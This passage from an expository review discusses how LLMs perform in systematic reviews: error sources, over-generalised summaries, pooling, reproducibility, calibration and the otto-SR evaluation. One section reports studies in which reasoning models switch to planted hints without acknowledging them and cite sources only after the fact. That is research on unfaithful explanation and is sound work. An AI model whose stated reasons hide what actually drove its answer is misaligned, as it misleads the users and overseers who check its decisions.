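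In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where such errors begin in three leading open-source deep-research systems, each made up of several agents. They compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. In one system, MS-Agent, the agent that summarised individual documents made mistakes in 0.9% of the sentences sampled, while the agent that wrote the report's chapters from the accumulated notes made mistakes in 61.6%. The chapter-writing agent ran on a stronger model (GPT-5 mini) than the summarising agent (GPT-5 nano), so the difference came from the task and not from a weaker model.

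Many of these mistakes were missing or incomplete citations for statements that the inputs did support. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the agent that assembled it, and about 31% of those were statements with no basis in its inputs. The automatic judging was also imperfect and matched people's verdicts on only 76% of 50 test sentences. Hirsch and colleagues do offer developers useful advice. When they gave the assembling agent the original passages instead of another agent's notes, and told it not to use uncited information, the share of properly supported claims rose by about five percentage points.

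Review teams should ask for the exact supporting passage with every claim, because checking a claim against a 30-page paper takes too long. Even when the passage supports the claim, the model may not have based the claim on it.

### Summaries that go further than the study

Suppose a trial found that a twelve-week class reduced falls among women over 80 in two Dutch towns. The summary "exercise classes prevent falls in older people" would cite a real trial on the right subject, but it would extend the result to men, younger people and other kinds of class. LLMs may do this because short, confident statements are common in the text they learned from, and because qualifications are easy to cut from a summary.

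The main evidence is from early 2025. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of three things:

- described a whole category without a number or a word like "many"
- put the result in the present tense
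- recommended an action

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. When the researchers simply asked the models to summarise the abstracts, the number rose to 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with Llama 3.3 70B, but only to 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies usually increased the number further. It rose to 80 with ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 with DeepSeek, but fell to 24 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For full medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the LLM summaries as in summaries experts had written for a medical digest.

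This test counts some harmless changes as generalisations. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" is enough, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the evidence justified the broader wording. All ten models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on newer ones. The closest study is *Generics in science communication* (2026), which asked people and LLMs to rate scientific conclusions. The LLMs rated unqualified generalisations more highly than either scientists or the public did. When asked how scientists should report findings, ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements, while the human respondents clearly didn't. That suggests the tendency has persisted beyond the 2025 models, but the survey measured preferences, not error rates in summaries.

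Retrieval doesn't solve this, because the model already has the correct text in its input. A fixed format may help more. If every claim has to state the population, comparison, effect size and confidence interval, a missing qualification is easy to see.

### Why a set of summaries isn't a synthesis

A review can summarize every study accurately and still lead readers to the wrong conclusion. Suppose four equally large trials each find that exercise classes prevent 6 falls per 100 people, with a standard error of 4. Each trial's 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 14, so no single trial rules out zero effect. A study-by-study summary would correctly report that four trials found no statistically significant effect, and most readers would conclude that the classes don't work.

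In the simplest meta-analysis, the weighted average is:

pooled effect = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …), where w = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

Here y is each trial's effect. The pooled effect is still 6, but its standard error is 1 ÷ √(w₁ + w₂ + …), which comes to 2. The confidence interval now runs from about 2 to 10. Together, the four trials are fairly good evidence that the classes work.

Averaging isn't always right, though. If supervised classes prevent 10 falls and home exercise leaflets prevent none, an average of 5 describes neither. The reviewer has to notice the pattern and ask whether something else might explain it, such as the supervised trials having recruited frailer people. The reviewer then has to judge how far to trust the answer. Under GRADE, a body of randomised trials starts with a high certainty rating, which reviewers lower for each serious problem.

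LLMs have done better at reading single papers than at this kind of weighing. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested several models on papers about microbes and cancer. GPT-5 models performed indistinguishably from experts on the structured tasks overall, but still needed to improve at criticising methods and spotting contradictions.

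In 2025, Polzak directly tested how well models weigh evidence. Each of 24 models received the studies behind a Cochrane conclusion and had to say whether the treatment led to a higher, lower or equal outcome, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The test had 284 of these questions, from 100 reviews. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, with 62.4% correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain", because they tended to choose a definite result. Telling them to consider study design and grade the evidence didn't fix this.

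DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study by itself pointed to Cochrane's answer, but only 41% of the time when none did. A synthesis adds most in the second group, as in the example of the four trials. The contrast is a little circular, because DeepSeek V3 also judged what each study pointed to. The test also put the models at a disadvantage, because they had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and abstracts for the rest, while Cochrane's reviewers could read more. These models are now far behind the best, so the scores are mainly useful for choosing which questions to test a new model on before trusting its conclusions.

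### What code can do, and what it can't

An LLM that works out a pooled effect in its head, so to speak, leaves nothing to check except the answer. If it writes a short program, or passes the numbers to an established one, a statistician can read the code and run it again. This works for much of a meta-analysis, but each calculation depends on a judgement:

| Part of the synthesis | What code can do | What someone still has to decide |
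|---|---|---|
| Combining results | Weight the trials, average them and calculate the confidence interval | Which trials and outcomes are similar enough to combine |
| Explaining differences | Measure variation beyond chance and compare subgroups | Which differences between the trials could plausibly matter |
| Looking for missing studies | Test whether small trials report larger effects | Whether unpublished trials are the reason |
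| Grading certainty | Apply agreed rules and thresholds | How serious each problem is |

A model can propose and explain answers to everything in the last column, but nobody can confirm those answers by running the task again.

*AutoForest* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a language model and standard statistical software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracts the results from each paper and explains where it found them. The user can correct any value before a standard package in R, a statistical language, pools the results and draws the forest plot, a chart of each study's effect. The system can assess risk of bias in a similar way, with the model answering RoB 2's detailed questions and the tool's official rules turning the answers into a rating. In a test on 32 forest plots from Cochrane reviews, the extraction was right 82% to 83% of the time before anyone edited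 it, so the pooled result could be wrong even when the arithmetic was correct.

Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, go further and automate the whole process, with GPT-5.4 mini reading the papers and fixed code doing the statistics. In July 2026 they had it repeat a published meta-analysis on whether messages written by LLMs persuade people more than messages written by humans. A run took about half an hour and cost about $1.50. The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

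| | Human meta-analysis | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Effects combined | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled effect (g) | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |

Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance used in earlier research. But the human reviewers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and people, while AutoSynthesis found that LLMs are more persuasive. A tolerance of 0.20 is too wide here, because AutoSynthesis's own result would also count as equivalent to no effect.

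The paper attributes the gap mainly to AutoSynthesis's search, which found five of the seven original studies and added three others, one of which wasn't about persuasion. The search probably doesn't explain all of it. Leaving out any one study kept the estimate between 0.13 and 0.16, so the irrelevant study doesn't seem to have caused the gap by itself. Where both teams used the same effect, the values correlated at only 0.69, which suggests that they extracted or calculated some of them differently.

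AutoSynthesis saves its extracted values and decisions, so a person could find the cause. That person should also check how the code handles 20 effects from eight studies. Effects from the same study are usually related, and if the program treats them as independent, the confidence interval will be too narrow. The team wrote its own statistical routines, so there is more to check than if it had used an established package.

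### False and retracted studies

Pooling also assumes that the studies are genuine. A single fabricated trial with a large sample and a dramatic result can dominate a meta-analysis, because the code weights studies by their reported precision. *MedMeta* (2026) gave models the abstracts behind 81 medical meta-analyses and asked for the overall conclusion. Supplying the evidence improved the answers more than extra medical training did. But when the researchers supplied incorrect evidence, none of the models they tested rejected it.

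This fits Polzak's finding that models accept weak studies too readily. It isn't direct evidence about retracted papers, and there has been little testing of how models handle those. Retracted papers should be easier to catch, because a program can check every included study against a list of retractions. Fraudulent trials that haven't been exposed are much harder to catch, and human reviewers miss them too.

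### A whole review compared with human authors

The best-known comparison on a complete review is by Sollini, Pini and colleagues, in *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, which *Scientific Reports* published online in November 2025. The team had already published a systematic review of a radioactive treatment for advanced prostate cancer. It gave AI systems the same job in three separate tasks, first in February 2025 and again in April. These are the April results for finding the 18 included studies and filling in a table of 198 data entries:

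| System | Included studies found | Entries fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 of 18 | 90.9% |
| ChatGPT (o4-mini-high) | 9 of 18 | 50.0% |
| Grok 3 | 8 of 18 | No valid result |
| Mistral Le Chat | 3 of 18 | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 of 18 | 93.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No database access | 81.8% |

Grok has no extraction score because it found the team's published review online and presented the review's table. The systems improved quickly at avoiding invented papers. In February, an earlier Gemini model listed 30 invented papers and no correct ones, while the results table for April shows no invented papers for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Claude's extraction accuracy fell from 92.4% to 81.8% between the two rounds, although the named model was the same.

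For the third task, each system received the 18 papers along with the human team's tables and figures, and had to write the article. This tested writing more than synthesis, since people had already done the analysis. Five of the paper's authors graded each section against the published review. The only sections they judged fully appropriate were a few titles. Many drafts left out items that PRISMA requires, and the shortest main text was 487 words, compared with 4,252 in the human article. Each draft took about five minutes, while the human authors had spent about 30 hours on the writing and 84 hours on all three tasks.

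The comparison was hard on the AI systems. Sollini and colleagues scored them on how well they matched the team's own article, so a different but reasonable discussion could lose marks. They also kept the prompts deliberately simple, to imitate researchers with no experience of prompting, and acknowledge that better prompts would probably have raised the scores. The study fairly represents what a novice got from a chatbot on one topic in early 2025. Its title is much broader, and uses the unqualified present tense that Peters and Chin-Yee warn about.

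## Can the system explain its decisions, and can others repeat them?

LLMs can write a reason for every decision in a review, but that reason may have played no part in the decision. A quotation from the paper being reviewed is often more useful, because a reader can check it without knowing how the model works. Repeating the decisions is harder, because commercial models tested between 2024 and early 2026 often changed some of their answers when researchers reran the same task. Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun it.

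### What a review has to explain

A reader of the review on falls might ask why the team excluded a well-known tai chi trial, where it found the number of falls in the exercise group, or why it gave a trial a high risk of bias. To answer the first two questions, the team has to name the criterion that the tai chi trial failed to meet and show where the number appears in the paper. For the rating, it has to explain how it got from a fact such as "20% dropped out" to a judgement about the result, so that the reader can follow the argument.

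Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues (2026), in *GUEST*, a set of guidelines for using generative AI in software-engineering reviews, want every conclusion to be traceable in this way. They point out that developers optimise most LLMs to give fluent, plausible answers, not to explain how they reached them. An AI system can offer three kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Example | What a reader can learn | Main weakness |
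|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale written by the model | "Excluded because the participants were too young" | Which criterion to check | It may have played no part in the decision |
| Quoted source passage | "Participants were aged 40 to 60" | Whether the paper supports the decision | There is nothing to quote when information is missing |
| Test that changes the input | Delete the sentence about age and screen the record again | Whether that sentence affected the decision | It takes extra runs, and the edited text may be unnatural |

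### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

A rationale can be plausible, meaning that it convinces the reader, without being faithful to what led to the decision. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg, and argues that faithfulness matters more in medicine. Suppose a model excludes a tai chi trial because the abstract never uses the word "exercise", but gives the lack of a control group as its reason. If the trial did lack one, the rationale is true and plausible but unfaithful.

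Researchers who evaluate review tools usually measure how plausible the tools' explanations are. In a pilot study for *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025), three experts rated 99% of the model's explanations for included passages as clear or highly clear, and 95% of those for excluded passages. These ratings suggest that readers can understand the explanations, but a clear explanation may not give the real reason for the model's decision.

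A rationale can help screeners even if it doesn't accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a case in which both human screeners missed a study of time pressure and improvisation in software teams, while both LLMs kept it. The screeners changed their decision after reading a rationale that pointed to information they had overlooked. They could check that information in the record, so it didn't matter how the model had reached its decision.

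### Do reasoning models mention what influenced them?

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting an influence and checking whether the model's explanation includes it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered every question once without a hint and again with hints towards a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning should include the hint.

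There were 10,276 such switches. According to an LLM judge, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 53.9% when the hint was an expert's opinion and 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the model in AgentSLR's main tests, the figures were 93% and 0%. Some of this gap is unsurprising because the prompt did not ask for a list of influences. But a review tool that saves only the final answer could lose the only record of the hint's influence.

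These percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. With a second method, Young got an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in an earlier study with less explicit hints, so comparisons between studies are unreliable.

Researchers also disagree about whether failing to mention a hint proves that a model's stated reasoning is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to consider an answer more carefully, but the reasons it then writes down might be what actually decides its answer, in which case its explanation would be incomplete but not false.

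Researchers can also test faithfulness by altering the reasoning itself. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini inserted errors, such as a wrong calculation or a swapped fact, into the written reasoning of 11 leading LLMs. In about a fifth of trials the answer stayed the same, even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on request. Some of those models may have silently corrected the error, but even then the written steps didn't determine the answer.

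Such tests are becoming harder for outsiders to run. According to *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recent Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models it covers show users only a summary of their reasoning. If the summary omits an influence, nobody outside the company can tell whether the full reasoning omitted it too.

### What this means for screening

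These tests used exam questions and planted hints, so their percentages don't measure how often screening rationales are unfaithful. But screening prompts can contain similar influences. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) built a system in which one model screens each abstract and a second reviews the decision. The second model receives the first one's verdict and confidence, which is similar to receiving a hint about what a professor thinks.

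When Godhwani and Benrimoh had GPT-5 nano screen 821 abstracts alone, it kept 322. When it reviewed Grok 4 Fast's decisions, the two models together kept only about 220, even though an abstract stayed in if either model kept it. GPT-5 nano must therefore have rejected many abstracts that it had kept when working alone, probably because it could see Grok's verdicts. They had planned to collect a short justification for each decision but dropped the idea for technical reasons, so nobody can check whether the justifications would have mentioned Grok.

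The simplest precaution is to keep such influences out of the prompt. A second screener doesn't need the first one's answer, and neither needs the authors' names or the journal. This is more reliable than asking a model whether they affected it, since models that are equally easy to sway can differ in what they disclose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how often models acknowledge planted biases. The biases turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 1.3% of GPT-4o's cases and 1.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's, but GPT-4o's reasoning acknowledged the bias 13% of the time and Claude's 75%.

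### Citations added after the answer

A citation can be correct without being faithful, because a document can support an answer that the model produced without using it. This is called post-rationalisation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that learned the capital of Germany in training, writes "Berlin", and then cites a retrieved document that agrees.

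Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for it in three steps:

1. A model answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence.
2. The researchers copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage that it hadn't cited for that sentence.
3. The model answered again, and the researchers checked whether the citation had moved to the altered passage.

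In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

The model changed its citation in 145 of 1,123 cases (13%) on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 2.9% of cases on a set based on other web pages. The planted words caused the change, because without them the model would have repeated its original citation. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did about equally badly.

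The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and measured how easily a citation moves, not how many ordinary citations are wrong. It is still a useful warning for data extraction, where a model might take a famous trial's result from its training and then look for a matching number in the paper. The entry is still correct if the cited passage reports that result for the right group at the right time. But the passage may merely contain the same number, in which case the entry may be wrong and a checker who looks only for the number will miss the error. Citations that don't support the claim at all are a separate and better-documented problem.

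### Changing the input to see what matters

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's own account of its decisions by changing its input and observing how the output changes. A team at McMaster University in Canada tested whether an LLM could do this for another model. Their paper, *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026), was published in *JMIR Medical Informatics*. The team had trained a classifier, BioLinkBERT, to estimate the probability that a medical study is methodologically rigorous, and they used GPT-4o to identify which words drove the classifier's estimates for 200 studies. Because GPT-4o was explaining another model, the results don't show how well it explains its own decisions.

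The team compared GPT-4o with two established methods. One of them, SHAP, is based on a game theory technique for dividing a prize among players. It hides different combinations of words and credits each word with its average effect on the estimate. If hiding "randomized" lowers the estimate by 0.2 when "blind" is visible and by 0.3 when "blind" is hidden, "randomized" gets 0.25. A real abstract has too many combinations to try, so the team used a version that hides words in groups.

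The other method, integrated gradients, uses the classifier's internal calculations. It starts with a blank text and moves towards the real one in 30 steps. At each step it measures how much a slight change in each word would affect the estimate, then it adds up these measurements to give each word a score.

GPT-4o used a tool that hid words and returned the classifier's new estimate. It hid each word separately, then tried 10 to 30 combinations of words in each of ten rounds, and finally scored the words. One version gave GPT-4o the words themselves, and the other gave it only their positions.

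To measure faithfulness, the team hid the words in order of their claimed importance and averaged the change in the estimate:

faithfulness score = average of [P(full text) − P(text with the top i words hidden)], for i = 1, 2, 3, …

If the estimate starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 as the top three words disappear, the score is the average of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, or 0.4. For words that lowered the estimate, the team measured the rise instead. The results were:

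| Method | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 |
| SHAP | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o, seeing the words | 0.029 |
| GPT-4o, seeing only positions | 0.025 |

SHAP and integrated gradients picked out sensible words such as "randomized" and "blind". GPT-4o treated "pilot" as a sign of rigour, although the classifier's training criteria and the other two methods indicated the opposite. GPT-4o was also the slowest method and cost about $1 per study.

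GPT-4o did badly on this test, but it had to combine hundreds of numerical results without writing code. A current agent could run SHAP instead. The score is also only a proxy for the truth, because nobody knows the classifier's real reasons. The word scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated at only 0.367.

Neither established method for explaining a model's output is easy to use on a commercial LLM. Integrated gradients needs access to the model's internals, which customers don't have. SHAP can work from outputs alone, but it needed 86 runs for a text of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, explaining 10,000 screening decisions would take 860,000 runs.

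A review team can run a much less demanding check on a few important decisions. If the stated reason for exclusion is the participants' age, the team can change "aged 45" to "aged 75" and rerun the record to see whether the decision changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used a similar idea, having ten models with downloadable weights propose a small edit that should reverse their own answer, then checking whether it did. In screening, an unchanged decision doesn't always mean that the rationale was false, because the trial may also fail another criterion. The team should also rerun the original record several times, in case the decision changes without any edit.

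### When a source passage is enough

Human reviewers also give incomplete reasons. A tired screener may reject the tai chi trial after reading only its title, then write "wrong intervention" on the form, and nobody asks for proof that this was the real reason. Readers of a review mainly want to know whether the trial should have been excluded, which they can judge from the trial report and the criteria. If the same evidence is available for an LLM's decision, it seems unreasonable to also demand a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

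This reply is convincing when the answer appears in the text. If a trial report states that 31 people in the exercise group fell within 12 months, a reviewer needs only the passage and the protocol to check the entry. The same applies to excluding a trial because its participants were too young or judging how a trial generated its random sequence.

Checking a decision against a quoted passage works less well when the decision depends on information missing from the paper. If a model records that a trial didn't report falls, there is no passage to quote, and the checker has to search the whole paper. A quoted passage can also be accurate but selective, as when a model quotes the result at six months and misses the one at twelve.

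A reader who disagrees with a system's judgement needs its argument as well as the passage it quotes, because the same passage can lead to different ratings. In Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5 mini received the same passages that human reviewers had used to assess 128 studies of industrial chemicals, but it matched the reviewers' agreed rating exactly only 64.5% of the time. The researchers warn against treating the model's justifications as reliable explanations of how it reached its ratings. A justification can still be worth reading even if it does not reflect that process, provided that the reader judges the argument on its merits.

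Source passages are also a poor way to detect bias across many decisions. Each exclusion might be defensible by itself even if the model applied the criteria more strictly to studies from little-known journals or poorer countries. Kitchenham and colleagues raise a similar concern about studies not in English, but know of no peer-reviewed work in their field that measures the risk in screening. To find such a bias, a team would have to change the journal or country in a set of records and compare the model's decisions.

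### Why the same prompt can give different answers

An LLM writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random, picking more likely tokens more often. If "include" has a probability of 51% and "exclude" 49%, repeated runs will split almost evenly. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token.

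A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical output. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A company's servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect that order. Even a tiny difference can alter a borderline decision. The McMaster team, which set GPT-4o's temperature to zero, was too optimistic in describing its output as deterministic.

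*Beyond Accuracy* (Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata, 2026), a different paper from the one on planted biases, tested whether LLMs repeat their screening decisions. Between May and October 2025, 12 LLMs each screened 518 papers from two reviews five times, at a temperature of zero. Agreement between runs ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a perfect 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B. But on one of the reviews, Llama was right only 66.8% of the time, slightly worse than if it had rejected every paper.

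Teams that run a downloadable model themselves have more control because they can fix the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 gave identical results in three runs on each of five reviews. Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't allow a fixed seed, and the number of full texts it left for people to read varied by one to four.

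### How much the answers change

*Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* ran 50 random records through GPT-4o several times. The model's decisions to include or exclude stayed the same, but its stated reason for exclusion sometimes differed. That may be harmless, since a record can fail several criteria at once. But a review has to report why it excluded studies at the full-text stage, so its published counts for each reason could depend on which run the reviewers used.

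*Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* reported less reassuring results after running each model twice on full texts. GPT-5 Pro's agreement with the human decisions, measured by kappa, was 0.399 on one run and 0.920 on the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.839 both times. A team that ran GPT-5 Pro only once could have judged it either very good or very poor.

People are inconsistent too. In Figalová and colleagues' study of gaze, the two human screenings disagreed on 98 eligible studies, while the two GPT-5.4 runs disagreed on 29. Across all the records, the human screenings agreed on 72.8% and the GPT runs on 91.7%. This comparison favours the model because different people did the human screenings. A fairer test would have the same person screen everything twice.

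Risk-of-bias ratings seem less stable than screening decisions. When Adam, Agai and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini five times, all five ratings were identical in 62% of cases. That share was 90% for conflicts of interest, but only 32% to 47% for selection bias, missing data and selective reporting. Five identical ratings is a demanding standard, and the published figures imply that any two runs would agree about 76% to 84% of the time, close to the 81% agreement between the two human reviewers.

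Hida and colleagues suggest running a model several times, accepting only unanimous decisions and sending the rest to a person. This catches decisions that depend on chance, but not mistakes the model makes every time, such as ChatGPT's misreading of patient registries. In the risk-of-bias study, taking the majority vote of five runs hardly improved agreement with human ratings. Cochrane is planning its own repeat-run test.

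### Updates and withdrawn models

Even a perfectly stable model's results can be repeated only while the model stays available and unchanged. Kitchenham and colleagues distinguish new versions, which developers announce and number, from smaller changes to the surrounding service, such as its safety filters, hidden instructions and PDF-reading software. Developers can make these smaller changes daily or even hourly without telling anyone. Such a change could explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extraction accuracy dropped between the two rounds of the prostate cancer study, but so could chance.

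Teams that use a model through its programming interface can often choose a dated version, such as the November 2024 version of GPT-4o in the McMaster study. This prevents an unnoticed switch to a newer model, but only until the developer withdraws the old one. *Testing the utility of GPT for title and abstract screening* warns that such withdrawals could make early results hard to reproduce. Living systematic reviews, which teams update as new studies appear, will have this problem repeatedly. When the model changes, the team should run the new one on some of the old records to check whether it applies the criteria the same way.

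Even if nobody can rerun a model, others can still audit its decisions. Figalová and colleagues published their input records, prompts, model outputs and analysis code. Another team can use these to recalculate every result and examine any decision, even though the same prompts might now produce different answers. A review team that uses a downloadable model can also archive the model file, but it may have to accept weaker performance, because the best downloadable models are some months behind the best commercial ones.

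### Does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

If a model's confidence were reliable, a team could accept its confident decisions and check the others. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. To measure this, researchers sort the decisions into groups with similar confidence and calculate:

calibration error = average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the size of each group

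A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. If a model assigns 95% confidence to each of 100 decisions and 80 are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy for that group is 0.15.

Godhwani and Benrimoh tested calibration on two mental health reviews, one with 821 abstracts and one with 7,741. The table gives some of their results for predicting which abstracts people had sent on to full-text reading, with sensitivity in brackets:

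| | Calibration error, smaller review | Calibration error, larger review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.08 (57%) | 0.06 (21%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 (73%) | 0.16 (45%) |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.18 (59%) | 0.23 (15%) |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.25 (81%) | 0.35 (15%) |
| Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5 nano, keeping a record if either did | 0.10 (71%) | 0.08 (23%) |

GPT-5 had a low calibration error but missed most of the relevant abstracts in the larger review. Godhwani and Benrimoh advise against relying on a single model's confidence. They conclude that pairing models improves calibration considerably, although it did little to improve sensitivity.

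The improvement from pairing may not be real, because the single models and the pairs don't seem to have been scored on the same records. The researchers also scored the models against the studies in the final review. In the larger review, switching to this standard changed the correct answer for only 588 of the 7,741 records, so it could have changed the calibration error by at most 0.08 if the calculation covered every record. But GPT-5's error rose from 0.06 to 0.43, so the single-model calculation probably covered only some of the records, perhaps those the model kept. Most of the pairs' scores are consistent with a calculation over all the records.

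The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5 nano together scored 0.08 to 0.09 on the larger review, about the same as the 0.085 that a program would have scored by giving every abstract a zero probability of being relevant.

Even good calibration wouldn't be enough for screening. In the earlier example with 10,000 records, the program that rejects everything would be perfectly calibrated if it assigned 99% confidence to each decision, while missing every relevant study. Before trusting a model's confident rejections, a team needs to read a sample of them and count the relevant studies in it.

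## Do AI systems already outperform human reviewers?

AI systems have outperformed human reviewers in several tests, at least at screening and data extraction. Systems built on models from 2024 and 2025 missed fewer relevant studies than people did and recorded data more accurately. However, developers ran some of the most impressive tests on their own systems, and better average performance doesn't show that a team can stop checking the output.

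### The case against constant checking

One argument for leaving an AI unchecked is that people often make mistakes. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 15% error rate in human data extraction. Most of these errors are minor, such as rounding mistakes, but some are more serious. People also miss studies during screening. When Sanghera and colleagues compared LLMs with human researchers on 800 records, the highest human sensitivity was 77.5%. A 2024 model reached 100%, but that was the best result from many combinations of model and prompt.

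A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can make its output worse. Suppose an AI extracts 93% of the values correctly, and a reviewer working alone would extract 80% correctly. If the reviewer extracts everything again and overrules the AI whenever they disagree, the final data will be only 80% correct. A reviewer who goes back to the paper to settle each disagreement should do much better, but that takes time.

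Human checking can use up most of the time that AI saves. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* (Kharawala, Jindal and colleagues) estimated the time per paper from records at a London consultancy. Extracting the data from one paper took a person three hours without AI and 70 minutes with it, including 45 minutes of human checking. Full-text screening took about ten minutes per paper with or without AI, because people spent eight minutes checking each AI decision.

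Reviews also become less useful when they are delayed. According to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*, even accelerated reviews in the early months of Covid-19 were often out of date when they were published. Cochrane has never updated nearly two thirds of its reviews. If nobody has time to update a ten-year-old review, an AI update with a few errors may serve doctors better than the old version.

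This argument depends on AI really being more accurate than the people who would check it. The best-known evidence for that comes from otto-SR.

### What otto-SR did

Christian Cao, then a medical student at the University of Toronto, led the project with collaborators at Harvard, MIT and other institutions. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, June 2025) reported the first results. The user uploads the records from a database search. Gemini 2.0 Flash turns the PDFs into structured text, GPT-4.1 screens the abstracts and then the full texts, and o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, extracts the data. All three models were out by April 2025 and now have successors.

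The team compared otto-SR with pairs of graduate-level researchers:

| | Test material | otto-SR | Paired humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening specificity | The same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction accuracy | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

In the earlier example of 10,000 records with 100 relevant studies, otto-SR would miss about three relevant studies and the human reviewers would miss about 18. Both would keep roughly 200 irrelevant records, so otto-SR didn't get its higher sensitivity just by keeping more records.

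The team then reran a whole issue of Cochrane reviews in two days, covering 12 reviews and 146,276 records. In the median review, otto-SR wrongly excluded no eligible studies and found two that the original reviewers had probably missed. With the new data, the results of two meta-analyses became statistically significant and those of a third lost significance.

Statistical significance changed in three of the 12 reviews, which can happen even when the estimate hardly changes. If exercise classes prevent 6 falls per 100 people with a standard error of 3.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 12.3, and the result isn't significant. Adding one small trial might cut the standard error to 2.9. The interval would then run from about 0.3 to 11.7, which is significant, although a doctor would have little reason to change any advice. The size of the change in each estimate matters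 more than the number of reviews in which significance changed.

The team estimated that people would have needed about 12 work-years to do the same work, which looks high. Specialists at one private company logged a median of 1,110 hours per review. At that rate, 12 reviews would take between six and seven work-years, and otto-SR did only part of the work in a review.

### How the claims changed

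Cao presented the results again in a May 2026 conference abstract, and the team has also released a revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. The screening and extraction scores are identical in all three abstracts, but other claims differ:

| | June 2025 preprint | May 2026 conference abstract | Revised preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks tested | Screening and extraction | Screening and extraction | Screening, extraction and risk of bias |
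| Eligible studies in the 12 Cochrane reviews | Median of 2 extra per review | 114, against the authors' 64 | 114, against the authors' 64 |
| Time for the 12 reviews | Two days | Two days | No figure |
| Human verification before the meta-analyses | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Two people |
| Description of performance | "Superhuman" | "Superhuman" | "High" |

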